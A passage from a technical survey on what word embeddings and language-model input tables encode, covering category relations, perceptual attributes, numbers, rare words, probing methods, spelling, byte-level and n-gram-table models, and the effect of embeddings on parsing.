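Cosine similarity can't express that every dog is an animal but not every animal is a dog, because it gives the same score in both directions. Researchers have therefore trained classifiers on labeled pairs of word vectors to predict whether the second word names a category that includes the first. In 2015, Omer Levy and three other researchers argued that such classifiers mostly learn which words are typical category names. A classifier trained on many correct pairs with *animal* as the category will accept *dog* and *animal*, but it is also likely to accept *chair* and *animal*.

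For the simplest classifiers, no training data can fix this. A linear classifier joins the two vectors end to end and computes

score(x, y) = **a**·**x** + **b**·**y** + k

where **a**, **b** and k are learned. It accepts a pair if the score is positive. Since each word contributes a fixed amount, whatever its partner,

score(dog, animal) + score(chair, furniture) = score(dog, furniture) + score(chair, animal)

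If the classifier accepts both true pairs, the left side is positive. The right side is then positive too, so the classifier accepts at least one false pair. This holds for any word vectors of any length. A network with a hidden layer can avoid the problem, but it may still learn to accept any pair that ends in *animal* if most such pairs in the training data are true.

Phrases in the training text such as *dogs and other animals* are evidence of which word names the broader category, but word2vec mostly discards this evidence when it turns the text into word pairs. The vectors still encode what kind of thing a word stands for, so a classifier trained only to recognise animals, which doesn't need to compare two words, can do quite well.

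### Colour, brightness and size

A classifier can learn from word vectors that dogs are animals more easily than that bananas are yellow. Rubinstein, Levi and colleagues tested this in *How Well Do Distributional Models Capture Different Types of Semantic Knowledge?* (2015) by training classifiers to predict properties of concrete nouns from four kinds of word vector. All four gave poor results for attributes such as colour and size, but better results for taxonomic properties such as being alive.

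In 2017, Lucy and Gauthier compared GloVe and word2vec vectors with features people had listed for everyday things. The vectors missed many obvious perceptual features but captured a thing's function and category better, according to *Leveraging Context for Perceptual Prediction Using Word Embeddings* (Carter, Keller and Hoffman, 2025). *A Neurobiologically Motivated Analysis of Distributional Semantic Models* (2018) likewise found that word vectors predicted social and cognitive attributes well, and perceptual and spatial ones less well.

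Some apparent successes need careful interpretation, because many studies predict how relevant an attribute is to a thing, not the attribute's value. Carter and colleagues used word2vec vectors to predict how much shape matters to the meaning of a concrete noun, with an R² of 0.60 (the predictions accounted for 60% of the variation in ratings). That doesn't mean the vectors show what shape the thing is.

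Brightness was a more direct test, since people had rated how bright or dark each thing is. For 42 nouns chosen because brightness matters to them, such as *charcoal* and *snow*, the R² was 0.09 with word2vec and 0.59 with vectors from the larger version of BERT that were averaged over about 250 sentences per word. A shortage of text alone can't account for word2vec's low score, since it had trained on about 100 billion words and BERT on about 3 billion, though some perceptual facts may be missing because writers seldom mention what everyone can see. BERT's advantage disappeared on 274 concrete nouns that weren't chosen for their brightness, where the R² was 0.02 for word2vec and zero for BERT.

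Even static vectors can contain perceptual facts that a direct comparison misses. Grand, Blank and colleagues (2022), in *Semantic projection recovers rich human knowledge of multiple object features*, drew a line in GloVe's vector space from *small* to *large* and measured how far along it each animal lay. The score for a horse, for example, is

**horse**·(**large** − **small**)

In the example above, the subtraction removes the shared component **c**, leaving only the part that concerns size. To make the line depend less on any one pair of words, they averaged the nine differences between *large*, *big* and *huge* on one side and *small*, *little* and *tiny* on the other.

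In one study, researchers scored words by the position of their vectors along a line between opposites, then compared the scores with ratings from 25 people per test. The 52 tests covered nine categories and 17 features. The median correlation was 0.47. It was 0.94 for the gender of first names, but −0.15 for how expensive cities are and −0.12 for whether professions work indoors or outdoors. People usually agreed with one another, so noisy ratings don't explain most of the failures. For some categories, the line between opposites may point the wrong way, or the text may contain too little information.

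When Grand and colleagues used only one end of the line, such as the words for *large*, the median correlation fell to 0.06. Plain distances to either end did even worse. The vectors contained the distinction between large and small things, but the component that *large* and *small* share masked it.

### Numbers

Word2vec treats *4817* and *4818* as separate words and ignores their digits, so it can learn a number's size only from the words around it. In *Do NLP Models Know Numbers?*, Wallace, Wang and colleagues (2019) tested how much it learns by training small neural networks on 80% of the numbers in a range and testing them on the other 20%. One network had to find the largest of five numbers of similar size, and another had to turn a vector back into the value of its number. The table gives the results for numbers from 0 to 9,999. The error is the root mean square, which gives large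 mistakes extra weight.

| Input | Largest of five | Typical error in value |
|---|---|---|
| Random vectors | 21% | 2,883 |
| word2vec | 71% | 333 |
| GloVe | 72% | 174 |
| BERT | 52% | 432 |
| ELMo | 76% | 62 |
| Untrained network that reads characters | 84% | 44 |

The random vectors were no better than always guessing the middle of the range, which would give an error of about 2,887. GloVe's error of 174 is less than 2% of the range, which is impressive for vectors trained only on co-occurrence but far too large to separate neighbouring numbers. In 2019, Aakanksha Naik and colleagues studied the same question using cosine distances instead of trained networks. They found that most word vectors captured approximate magnitude but connected *3* poorly with *three*.

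The networks learned much less about numbers outside the training range. After training on numbers up to 150, they had to find the largest of five numbers between 151 and 160. They were right 19% of the time with GloVe and 14% with word2vec, no better than guessing (20%), but 80% of the time with the untrained character network. A number's digits indicate its size, but a system that looks up whole words discards them before training begins.

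Rough magnitudes can still be enough for a practical system. Wallace and colleagues examined a question-answering network that used GloVe vectors and a character network. Its F1 was 49 on the full test but 89 on questions about which of two things is bigger, longer or later. When they multiplied the numbers in the passages by a factor between 11 and 100, its score on questions about the longest or shortest of several things fell from 67.7 to 32.0.

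### Rare words

The vector of a rare word is unreliable mainly because the training text contains so little information about the word. Suppose a word occurs 20 times, the minimum in the vocabulary of Yaghoobzadeh and colleagues, and word2vec uses windows of up to five words on each side. Because word2vec varies the window size at random, it pairs the word with an average of about six neighbours per occurrence, or about 120 in total. It has to estimate the 300 or 400 numbers in the word's vector from those 120 pairs.

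The noise can blur real differences and also create false ones. Hill and colleagues mention *camel* and *dromedary* as words that mean nearly the same thing but rarely occur together. If a corpus has only a few sentences about dromedaries, and several happen to be about a race in Dubai, *dromedary* may end up closer to *jockey* than to *camel*. Extra dimensions won't help, because they give the vector more room to fit the same few sentences. More text will help, but it helps rare words more than rare senses of common words, because every new sentence with *dromedary* is evidence about that word, while most new sentences with *apple* will be about its common senses.

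### What a probe can prove

Most of the evidence in this field comes from probes, such as the classifiers for semantic classes and the networks that decode numbers. When a probe succeeds on words it wasn't trained on, the vectors must contain the information it predicts. The random vectors in the number test are a useful check. Each number has a distinct vector, but the vectors contain no information about size, so if a probe did well with them, the test would be flawed.

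A probe's success doesn't show where the information came from. The character network that did best in the table had never been trained, so its success came from the probe's training and the way the network processes digits. Success also doesn't show that the probe learned the intended relation. The classifiers for *dog* and *animal* could score well by recognising category names.

A network's failure to decode a value proves even less, as Pimentel and colleagues' results with BERT already suggested. Wallace and colleagues also gave their networks a "vector" containing only the logarithm of the value they were supposed to find. On the range from 0 to 9,999, the network that decoded it had a typical error of about 276, worse than with GloVe. The answer was in the input, but that kind of network was hard to train on such a wide range. If Wallace and colleagues hadn't known what the vector contained,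 they might have concluded that the information was missing.

It therefore helps to use several probes. In the test of semantic classes, raising ordinary skip-gram vectors from 100 to 400 dimensions improved the neural network's F1 from 0.773 to 0.786 but lowered the nearest-neighbour score from 0.738 to 0.727. The longer vectors contained more information about the classes, but also more about the peculiarities of each word, which made similarity between vectors a worse guide to class. Someone using only the nearest-neighbour test would have concluded that the extra dimensions removed information.

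Grand and colleagues' projection avoids some of these problems because it isn't trained, so it can't learn a shortcut from labelled examples. The user still chooses the words at each end of the line. But the projection tests only one direction, so it misses information that lies in another. Finding information with any probe also doesn't show that a language system uses it. For example, the equally weighted sense vectors did best in the probes but worst in the practical tasks.

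### The input tables of language models

A large language model's input table also has only one row for all the senses of *tie*. Arora and colleagues' formula may not describe that row, because their proof concerns vectors fitted to neighbouring words, while training adjusts a language model's rows for use by the layers above them. Those layers can amplify a weak direction, such as the one that separates *large* from *small*, so the model may still distinguish two words whose rows have a high cosine.

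Numbers show more clearly that what a row can hold depends on how the model splits text. Wallace and colleagues suspect that BERT did badly on number tests because it splits numbers into pieces, and two numbers of nearly the same size can be split quite differently. When a number is split, no single row represents the whole number, so later layers have to combine the pieces. ELMo starts from characters instead. Its vectors did about equally well on the tests before and after it took account of context, so most of their information about size was already present at the input.

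Recent studies of these distinctions often look at vectors from higher up in a model. Carter and colleagues took theirs from BERT's last layer, and *Revealing the Numeracy Gap* (2025) examines numbers in models that turn a whole sentence or paragraph into one vector, including some from the Qwen and Mistral families. Such vectors reflect both the input table and the network's later processing, so results from them don't show whether the table's rows contained the distinction. Bochkov's models with fixed binary codes show how much the later layers can supply, since those codes identify the token but contain nothing else about senses, opposites, colours or sizes.

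## What can context, spelling and larger tables add back?

The rest of a sentence usually settles which meaning of a word the writer intended, even when the word's vector blurs several meanings together. This context gives little clue to the word's spelling, so a language model has to learn spelling from indirect evidence or read units smaller than words. Adding rows to the embedding table for pairs and triples of tokens also improves language models. The extra rows mostly reduce the network's computation, because the input already contains the tokens in each pair or triple.

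### One row, two vectors

*Bank* has the same row in the embedding table in both *The river burst its bank* and *The loan came from the bank*. A network that received only this row couldn't distinguish the two meanings, but it also receives the rows for *river* and *loan*. If every row in the table is different, the list of rows determines the sentence, so in principle it preserves anything a reader could work out from the sentence.

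Transformers combine the rows through a step called attention. In each layer, every token's vector **h**ᵢ gains a weighted sum of vectors computed from the tokens in the text:

new **h**ᵢ = **h**ᵢ + sum over j of aᵢⱼ · **Vh**ⱼ

Here **V** is a learned matrix, and the weights aᵢⱼ are positive and add up to 1. The layer computes a query vector from token i and a key vector from every token j, then gives the largest weights to the tokens whose keys have the largest dot products with the query.

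Suppose each vector has only two numbers, the first for money and the second for water. *Bank* is (0.6, 0.4), *loan* is (1, 0) and *river* is (0, 1). To keep the arithmetic simple, assume that **V** leaves vectors unchanged and that the weights for *bank* are 0.8 on the informative word (*loan* or *river*), 0.2 on *bank* itself and 0 on all other words.

| Sentence | Input vector of *bank* | Added by attention | New vector |
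|---|---|---|---|
| The river burst its bank | (0.6, 0.4) | (0.12, 0.88) | (0.72, 1.28) |
| The loan came from the bank | (0.6, 0.4) | (0.92, 0.08) | (1.52, 0.48) |

The first vector is now closer to the water meaning and the second to the money meaning. They differ entirely because of *river* and *loan*, so the row for *bank* only had to be compatible with both meanings.

BERT's attention covers the words both before and after each word. A model that generates text from left to right can use only earlier words, so in *The bank approved the loan* its vector for *bank* stays ambiguous. But its vector for *loan* can draw on both words, so the model can resolve the meaning of *bank* before it predicts what comes next.

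In a real model the process can take several layers. *Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup* (Cheng, Tian and colleagues, 2026) reproduces an example from earlier work, in which a language model described its own vector for *Wales*, layer by layer, in the text *Diana, Princess of Wales*. After the first two layers, the model described a country in the United Kingdom. By the fourth it described a royal title, by the fifth the title for the wife of the Prince of Wales, and only at the sixth Diana herself.

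### How often context settles the sense

Word sense disambiguation is the standard test of this ability. The system is given a word in a sentence and has to pick the right sense from WordNet, which draws very fine distinctions between senses. In *English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026*, Philippov, Salman and colleagues (2026) scored old and new systems on the same 4,861 cases, and also rescored the same answers with WordNet's senses merged into broader ones.

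| System | WordNet senses | Broader senses |
|---|---|---|
| Always the most common sense | 61.6% | 76.6% |
| BEM (2020) | 79.7% | 91.0% |
| ConSeC (2021) | 84.9% | 93.9% |
| GPT-5.5 (2026) | 95.6% | 98.7% |

The first row shows roughly what static vectors, which are not in the comparison, could achieve alone. A method that uses only the word, without its sentence, must give the same answer every time, so it can hardly do better than choosing the word's most common sense. BEM and ConSeC, which were trained specifically for this task, use the sentence and the dictionary definitions and close about half the gap between the first row and a perfect score. Claude Fable 5 (95.2%) and Gemini 3.1 Pro (94.9%) scored too close to GPT-5.5 for the test to separate them.

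Part of the recent progress comes from corrected labels. The same GPT-5.5 answers score only 85.4% against the original labels. Earlier researchers had corrected many of these, and Philippov and colleagues then had three lexicographers review 363 suspicious cases, which changed 211 more labels. Using GPT-5.5 to find those cases might have favoured it. But the lexicographers' corrections raised the score of Claude Fable 5, which came out after the cases were selected, by 3.3 points, almost as much as the 3.8 points GPT-5.5 gained.

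Having the sentence helps little if a model can't use it well. Phi-4 Mini, a small language model, got the same sentences and lists of senses but scored 64.0%, barely above the method that ignores context. The lists also make the task easier than ordinary reading, where nobody supplies the possible senses.

### How the rows develop during training

If later layers can work out a word's sense, the input rows may not need to hold the same information as word2vec vectors. In *Vocabulary embeddings organize linguistic structure early in language model training*, Papadimitriou and Prince (2025) examined the tables of two language models, Pythia 12B and OLMo 7B, at 339 points during training. At each point they measured the distances between words' rows and checked how well these distances matched human similarity ratings, parts of speech and verb classes.

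The match with human ratings on SimLex-999 came close to its final level within 10,000 training steps, about 7% of Pythia's training. In Pythia, the match with each grammatical classification peaked at around 15% of training and then fell slightly. In OLMo, the match with parts of speech kept rising. As with cosine similarity, a lower match doesn't prove that the information is gone.

The finished Pythia table separates similarity from association much better than GloVe does. On pairs of similar words, such as *car* and *truck*, its distances correlated with human ratings at 0.56, compared with 0.59 for GloVe. On pairs that are related but not similar, such as *car* and *road*, the correlations were 0.21 for Pythia and 0.50 for GloVe. Perhaps a language model's rows don't have to encode that cars go with roads, because attention can infer the topic from the other words in the text. Papadimitriou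 and Prince didn't test this.

The embeddings of rare words develop more slowly, because training changes a token's input row only when the token occurs. Papadimitriou and Prince divided the 1,000 most common words into ten groups by frequency. Only the rows for the top 100 lost all trace of their random initial values. After the first 15% of training, the biggest changes were among rare technical nouns, which moved closer to their plurals. So a rare word's row can still contain noise from its initial values when training ends, even in a model with 12 billion parameters.

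### Letters

Context is much less help with spelling. A recipe that mentions strawberries may show that they are red and sweet, but not how many *r*'s the word contains. The row doesn't give this count explicitly either, since a token's index is unrelated to its letters.

Models nevertheless learn a good deal about spelling. *What do tokens know about their characters* (2022) suggests two ways this could happen. First, some letters correlate with grammar or meaning. Many English words that end in *-ly* are adverbs, so an embedding that marks a word as an adverb also gives a clue to its last letter. Second, the same word may be a single token in one place and several tokens in another, perhaps because of a capital letter or a typo. The model can then learn that the single token and the several tokens represent the same word.

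*Models In a Spelling Bee* (2021) tested how much spelling knowledge the input table holds by training a probe to spell tokens from their embeddings alone. The probe spelled tokens of two to four letters accurately but got hardly any with six or more completely right, at least after the researchers removed similar tokens from its training data. It also did better on common tokens, but short tokens tend to be common, so the results don't show whether length or frequency mattered more.

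In *Character Information in Language Models*, Acharya, Rimal and colleagues (2026) tested 16 open models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. They put common words of three to nine letters into a neutral sentence, such as *The word "cat" appears in this sentence*, and trained linear probes to predict properties of each word's spelling. They compared the probes with simple predictors that were given facts such as the word's length and which letters it contains, but not their order. For the last letter, the probes beat the best such predictor by 31 percentage points on average, and about 73% of that advantage was already present in the input table. The table accounted for 82% of the advantage for a word's most frequent letter, and a little over half for its first letter.

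Word length, by contrast, could be predicted no better from the vectors at the word itself than from its set of letters. When the task was to give the length, and the prompt included three worked examples, a probe at the position of the answer beat the letter-based predictor by 38 points. The network apparently computes a word's length when the task requires it.

In *Spelling-out is not Straightforward* (2025), a linear probe couldn't extract letters from the input embeddings at all, so the researchers switched to a small neural network. According to Acharya and colleagues, that study found that letters after the first are only partly present in the input table and that later layers reconstruct them. The two studies disagree about linear probes, perhaps because Acharya and colleagues used only common words, whose rows hold the most information about spelling.

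Models don't always use what they have learned about letters. In *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026), models from the LLaMA-3.2, Qwen-2.5 and Gemma-2 families counted letters in words with close to 33% accuracy, the score for random guessing. The Qwen and Gemma models nearly always gave the same answer, usually 1. These are small models from 2024, so the result may not hold for the strongest current ones. Size made a clear difference among the models that Acharya and colleagues tested. In the smallest, a probe for the last letter scored 5 points lower at the answer than at the word itself. In Phi-4, with 14 billion parameters, it scored 9 points higher at the answer. The vectors at the word itself did not reliably reveal more about spelling in larger models. The improvement at the answer came from the later layers and appeared only when the prompt asked about the spelling.

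### Reading bytes

A model that reads bytes gets the spelling with its input, because each English letter is one byte. But its input is longer, since a text has at least four times as many bytes as tokens. Bolmo, which the Allen Institute for AI released in December 2025, makes up for most of that extra length by grouping bytes into patches about as long as ordinary tokens. Minixhofer, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Bolmo*, built it by converting Olmo 3 7B, a language model that reads word pieces, rather than training it from scratch.

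Bolmo first looks up a vector for each byte, and a small recurrent network mixes in information from the bytes before it. Another component marks where each patch ends, using one byte of lookahead. In *the flowerbed*, for example, the *b* after *flower* helps it end a patch there. The last byte's vector then represents the whole patch. Olmo's original transformer layers process the patches, and a second small network uses the results to predict the next byte.

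In the first stage of the conversion, the researchers froze the transformer layers and trained the new parts to imitate the old model. The patch vectors had to produce nearly the same results as Olmo's token embeddings after passing through the first four layers, and the output had to give each piece of text the same probability as before. In the second stage, they trained the entire model on 39.3 billion tokens, less than 1% of a typical training run.

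The table compares Bolmo with its parent, and with a copy of the parent that had the same amount of further training on the same data. CUTE tests models on tasks such as spelling a word, reversing it or swapping two of its letters, and EXECUTE does the same in several languages. The other rows are averages over groups of tests.

| Test | Olmo 3 | Olmo 3, trained further | Bolmo |
|---|---|---|---|
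| CUTE | 56.9 | 72.9 | 78.6 |
| EXECUTE | 55.1 | 69.2 | 71.6 |
| Programming | 39.5 | 37.8 | 40.7 |
| Mathematics | 55.3 | 49.8 | 48.9 |
| Science questions | 66.3 | 66.1 | 65.5 |

Bolmo beats its parent, Olmo 3, by 21.7 points on CUTE, but 16 of those points also appear in a further-trained copy of Olmo 3 that still reads word pieces. The further training included 75 million tokens of spelling exercises, which taught the copy much of what Olmo 3 had lacked. Reading bytes added the other 5.7 points on CUTE, and only 2.4 on EXECUTE. Three earlier byte-level models of similar size scored between 50.8 and 54.2 on CUTE, below the original Olmo 3, so having the letters in the input doesn't guarantee that a model can work with them. Most of Bolmo's losses in mathematics also appear in the further-trained copy, so the switch to bytes didn't cause them.

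Bolmo still uses its parent model's embedding table. For each byte, it finds the longest token that ends there and adds that token's row to the byte's vector. Minixhofer and colleagues report that a larger recurrent network would generally do as well without these rows, but that looking them up takes less computation.

They also found that embedding tables are hard to compress into fewer dimensions. They computed the singular values of the input and output tables of several language models. In every table except the input table of Qwen3-4B-Base, the values declined smoothly, with a steep drop only near the end. When they gave Bolmo's first network narrower vectors and then widened them with a matrix, the restricted rank limited performance.

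A smooth decline doesn't prove that all the directions carry information about words, because noise also spreads over many directions. The result may therefore be consistent with the finding that most directions in GPT-2's table resemble random noise. Bolmo's task was also harder than a new model's would be, because its network had to reproduce vectors that the transformer layers already relied on, whereas the layers in Bochkov's experiments could adapt to 16-digit codes from the start.

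### Rows for pairs and triples

Several recent models keep the ordinary input table and add rows for sequences of tokens. In *Over-Tokenized Transformer*, Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) sum three vectors at each position, one for the current token, one for the last two tokens together and one for the last three. The model still predicts one ordinary token at a time. With 12.8 million extra rows, a model with 400 million other parameters reached the same training loss (a measure of how badly a model predicts the next token) as an ordinary model with a billion parameters. In another series of models, loss fell by about 0.015 each time the number of added rows quadrupled.

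Gains on practical tests were smaller. In a model with 1.3 billion parameters, the extra rows raised average accuracy on five benchmarks from 51.0% to 52.4%. In a model with 7 billion parameters, they raised it from 60.1% to 60.8%, although the added table held 26.3 billion numbers.

Do such gains come merely from having more parameters? Huang and colleagues ran an experiment that helps to answer this. Their vocabulary has V = 50,280 tokens, which makes about 2.5 billion possible pairs, so pairs have to share rows. If token x follows token y, the pair gets the number x + V·y, and the remainder after dividing by the number of rows, m, picks its row. With m at about 3.2 million, roughly 790 pairs share each row. But for a suitable m, no two pairs with the same current token share one, so the pair's row and the ordinary row for x together still identify y. If m is exactly 64V, the remainder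 depends only on x and on the remainder of y divided by 64. Some 786 possible previous tokens then become indistinguishable. After 50 billion tokens of training, the losses were:

| Input | Loss |
|---|---|
| Ordinary table | 2.714 |
| Plus pair rows, m = 64V | 2.702 |
| Plus pair rows, suitable m | 2.678 |
| Pair rows only | 2.785 |

The two enlarged tables have almost the same number of parameters, but the one that blurs the previous token brings only a third of the gain. The gain therefore depends more on what the rows distinguish than on how many numbers they contain. The network in the last line has no ordinary row, so it can't be sure from the input vector which token it has just read, and it does worse than with no pair rows at all.

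Cheng and colleagues, at DeepSeek and Peking University, made a stricter comparison with a lookup module called Engram. They started from a mixture-of-experts model, which contains many small networks and uses only a few of them for each token. For the Engram version, they cut the number of networks to choose from in each layer from 72 to 55 and used the saved parameters for a table of pairs and triples of tokens. The original and the Engram version both had 26.7 billion parameters, did the same amount of computation per token and were trained on the same text. The Engram version scored 60.4% on MMLU, against 57.4% for the original, and 55.9% on a set of hard reasoning problems, against 50.9%. In smaller trials, models did best when the table had 20% to 25% of the parameters that a model doesn't use for every token, and beyond some point a larger share made them worse.

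The vectors from Engram's table enter at the second and fifteenth layers rather than at the input layer. The network multiplies them by a number between 0 and 1 that depends on the context, so it can almost switch off a stored vector that doesn't fit the sentence. The table also treats tokens such as *Apple* and *apple* as the same, which merges 23% of the vocabulary. Removing this step made the results worse. The merging does no lasting harm because the ordinary input table still keeps the two tokens separate.

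None of this shows that the ordinary rows had lost information. When the model processes *Wales*, its input already includes the rows for *Princess* and *of*, so a single row for all three words adds no information about the sentence. It does save the network from having to combine the separate rows. Cheng and colleagues found that the vectors at Engram's fifth layer most resembled those at about the twelfth layer of the original model. In Xu and colleagues' terms, the added rows make information more usable without increasing its amount.

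A better test of the ordinary rows is to give the model more numbers for each single token. The limited evidence suggests that this doesn't help. In *Tokenizer-Agnostic Engram Module* (2026), a model received a frozen lookup table that another model had trained. Switching the table off made a substantial difference when the table covered sequences of up to seven units, but hardly any when it covered only single units. With single units, the extra parameters slightly hindered training. *Lngram* (2026), which looks up patterns in a network's internal vectors instead of its tokens, also had its best average result with sequences of two and three. Neither experiment changed the width of the input table itself, so they don't rule out a benefit from wider rows.

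In *onóna*, Luo, Cai and colleagues (2026) trained two complete embedding tables and gave the network the average of the two rows for each token. After training, the two input tables can be merged into one of ordinary size without changing the model's results. Their models usually improved, but they got the full gain only when the second table was also used to produce the output.

The scarcity of text containing rare words also limits larger tables. *Beyond N-gram* (2026) reports that as a lookup table grows, the share of its rows that get enough training drops sharply. The rows for common tokens develop strong features, while many of the others stay close to their initial values. Most sequences of three tokens are rarer than any of the tokens in them, so a table for triples needs far more training text than a table for single tokens.

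## Does the loss limit parsing?

Information missing from word vectors has had little effect on parsing in most experiments. A parser with enough training sentences learns most of the grammatical facts that embeddings could supply, and a word's context and spelling provide much of the rest. In one experiment, removing information from the vectors improved the parser.

Parsers learn from treebanks, collections of sentences that linguists have annotated with syntax trees. The Penn Treebank, the standard one for English, has about 40,000 training sentences from the *Wall Street Journal*. Embeddings are usually trained on far more text, but that text has no grammatical annotations.

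### Adding embeddings to a strong parser

Andreas and Klein (2014), in *How much do word embeddings encode about syntax?*, added embeddings to the Berkeley parser, a leading constituency parser. Because the parser had used no vectors before, it was easy to tell what the embeddings contributed. The Penn Treebank labels each word with a part of speech, and the Berkeley parser automatically splits these labels into finer types. It can learn, for example, that *the* and *this* behave differently although both are determiners. For each type, it stores the probability of every word in a table.

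Andreas and Klein tried three ways of using embeddings to improve a parser. The simplest was to replace each word missing from the training sentences with the known word whose vector was closest. If the training sentences contain *hello* but not *hey*, the parser can treat *hey* as *hello*.

They also let similar words share evidence. First names are individually rare in the treebank, but they have similar vectors, so what the parser learns about one could help with the others. The probability of word w for type t became

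p(w | t) = (1/Z) · sum over words w′ of α(t, w′) · exp(−b‖**v**(w) − **v**(w′)‖²)

where **v**(w) is the embedding of w, α(t, w′) is a weight learned from the treebank, b controls how fast the influence fades with distance, and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. With a very large b, each word depends only on its own weight, as in the original parser. With b = 0, all words get the same probability.

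The last method gave a related parser the embedding itself. Andreas and Klein divided the values in each dimension into ranges and gave the parser the range each word fell into. They compared this version with one that received only the word's identity.

The table shows F1 on development data, using 50-dimensional embeddings that Ronan Collobert and colleagues published in 2011. Results with word2vec embeddings were similar.

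| Parser | 300 training sentences | 3,000 | 39,832 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Berkeley parser, no embeddings | 71.88 | 84.70 | 91.13 |
| Nearest known word | 72.20 | 84.77 | 91.22 |
| Shared evidence | 72.21 | 84.55 | 91.11 |
| Related parser, word identity only | 67.27 | 82.77 | 90.65 |
| Related parser, identity and embedding | 70.32 | 83.78 | 91.08 |

The last two rows show that the embeddings contain grammatical information, because adding them raised F1 by 3 points when the parser had only 300 sentences to learn from. But the Berkeley parser did better without embeddings than this parser did with them, and adding embeddings to the Berkeley parser improved its score by at most about a third of a point.

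Andreas and Klein evaluated a combination of the first two methods on test data. F1 rose from 72.02 to 72.43 with 300 training sentences and from 84.09 to 84.36 with 3,000, but fell from 90.70 to 90.11 with the full treebank. The combination also made no significant difference on French, or when a parser trained on newspaper text parsed the Brown corpus, a collection of many kinds of English writing. They conclude that the parser can learn the same distinctions from a small amount of labelled data.

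### Why dependency parsers gain more

Dependency parsers have benefited more from embeddings. *What's in an Embedding?* (Köhn, 2015) reviews two sets of results from the same parser. In one, embeddings improved accuracy by 0.2 to 0.5 percentage points when the parser also received part-of-speech tags, and by up to 4 points when it didn't. In the other, from earlier work by Köhn and colleagues, the gain was 5 to 7 points, depending on the language, when the parser had neither tags nor other information about word forms, such as case or number.

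These gains are compatible with the near-zero result for constituency parsing. The trees in a constituency treebank include a part of speech for every word, so a constituency parser learns word categories during training. A dependency tree contains only links between words, so a dependency parser has to get the categories from somewhere else, and embeddings are one possible source. Andreas and Klein suggested this explanation but did not test it.

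Lei, Xin and colleagues (2014), in *Low-Rank Tensors for Scoring Dependency Structures*, provide some support for it. Theirs is the parser in both sets of results that Köhn reviews. It learns two short vectors for each word in a sentence, one for its role as a head and one for its role as a dependent, and a third vector for the link between them, which reflects how far apart the two words are. The score of a link is

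sum over dimensions i of **h**ᵢ · **m**ᵢ · **a**ᵢ

where **h** is the head's vector, **m** the dependent's and **a** the link's. An ordinary parser with a separate weight for each pair of words learns nothing about a pair it has never met. This formula still gives the pair a useful score, because each word's vector also reflects its other links.

On English, a simple version of the parser scored 90.49% without part-of-speech tags. The baseline scored 86.70% without tags and 90.58% with 12 basic tags. The learned vectors therefore recovered nearly all the accuracy the baseline lost without tags, and they did not need pretrained embeddings. A dependency parser, too, can learn word categories from a treebank if its design lets it apply what it learns about one word to related words.

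Embeddings can still help a parser that has part-of-speech tags. In *Tailoring Continuous Word Representations for Dependency Parsing*, Bansal, Gimpel and Livescu (2014) added embeddings to a parser that used automatic tags. This raised its unlabeled attachment score (UAS) on newspaper text from 91.95% to between 92.26% and 92.69%. Brown clusters, an older method that sorts words into a hierarchy of groups without giving them vectors, matched the best of these results. So the parser probably benefited from information about which words belong together and needed little of the finer detail in the vectors.

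How the parser received the embeddings also mattered. When Bansal and colleagues divided each dimension into ranges, much as Andreas and Klein had done, test scores hardly changed. Scores improved only when they grouped words by the distances between whole vectors and gave the parser the groups. A single dimension rarely corresponds to a useful distinction, since the information is spread over many of them. Some of Andreas and Klein's weak results may therefore reflect a format that the parser couldn't use well. This doesn't apply to their other two methods, which used distances between whole vectors.

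### Contexts that preserve grammar

Word2vec discards word order and anything outside its window, which seems a serious loss for a parser. Bansal and colleagues measured the effect of the window by training skip-gram vectors on 43 million words of news with different window sizes. They also trained vectors on the output of their own parser, so that a word's context was its head, its head's head and its dependents, wherever they appeared in the sentence.

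The table's second column shows how well groups of similar vectors match parts of speech. The third shows the correlation with human ratings on WordSim353, and the last shows the parser's UAS on development data. Without embeddings, the parser's UAS was 92.38%.

| Context | Match with parts of speech | WordSim353 | UAS |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 words on each side | 71.5% | 0.446 | 92.70% |
| 5 words on each side | 81.1% | 0.444 | 92.86% |
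| 1 word on each side | 86.6% | 0.378 | 92.94% |
| Links in the parse tree | 88.3% | 0.346 | 93.33% |

The vectors that did best on word similarity were the worst for parsing. A wide window groups words on the same topic, such as *takeoff*, *airport* and *landings*, even when they are different parts of speech, while a window of one word groups *Mr.* with *Mrs.* and *his* with *her*. But narrowing the window from ten words to one raised the parser's score by only 0.24 points.

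The wide window may not even have removed the information about parts of speech. Köhn trained linear classifiers to predict a word's part of speech from its skip-gram vector, and they were right 94.4% of the time whether the window covered two words on each side or five. Bansal and colleagues' groups, however, matched parts of speech almost 5 points less well with the wider window. The wider window apparently kept the information but made it harder to find from distances between vectors.

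Ling, Dyer and colleagues (2015) restored word order to word2vec in *Two/Too Simple Adaptations of Word2Vec for Syntax Problems*. Many kinds of words occur near *the*, but the word directly after it is likely to be a noun. Ordinary skip-gram can't learn this difference because it uses the same set of context vectors for every position in the window. Their structured skip-gram has a separate set for each position, so with five words on each side, every word has ten context vectors. They also changed CBOW, the version of word2vec that predicts a word from its neighbours, to join the neighbours' vectors end to end in order instead of adding them up.

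They trained 50-dimensional vectors on 1.9 billion words of Wikipedia and used them as starting values for two networks, a part-of-speech tagger and a dependency parser. The table gives the parser's labeled attachment score (LAS) as well as its UAS:

| Vectors | Tagging accuracy | UAS | LAS |
|---|---|---|---|
| CBOW | 96.13% | 91.52% | 88.93% |
| CBOW with order | 97.01% | 92.00% | 89.70% |
| Skip-gram | 96.68% | 91.90% | 89.55% |
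| Skip-gram with order | 97.05% | 92.24% | 89.92% |

Including word order in the vectors helped in every comparison, but it raised the parser's scores by less than a point. With skip-gram vectors, it reduced the parser's labeled errors by about 3.5%. The networks also adjusted the vectors during training, which could have supplied some of the information that the ordinary versions lacked.

Levy and Goldberg (2014), in *Dependency-Based Word Embeddings*, replaced the window with grammatical links, as Bansal and colleagues did, and used a different context for each type of link. In their example, *Australian scientist discovers star with telescope*, a window of two words on each side pairs *discovers* with *Australian*, *scientist*, *star* and *with*. It includes *Australian*, which has no direct link to the verb, and misses *telescope*. The grammatical contexts of *discovers* are *scientist*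 as subject, *star* as object and *telescope* attached by *with*. These contexts record who discovered what, the same kind of information that ordinary word pairs lose in *the dog chased the cat*.

Vectors trained on grammatical contexts group words that behave alike. With an ordinary window of five words, the nearest neighbours of *florida* include *gainesville*, *jacksonville* and *tampa*, all cities in the state. With grammatical contexts, they are other states, such as *texas*, *louisiana* and *georgia*. But Levy and Goldberg report that these vectors do dramatically worse on analogy questions.

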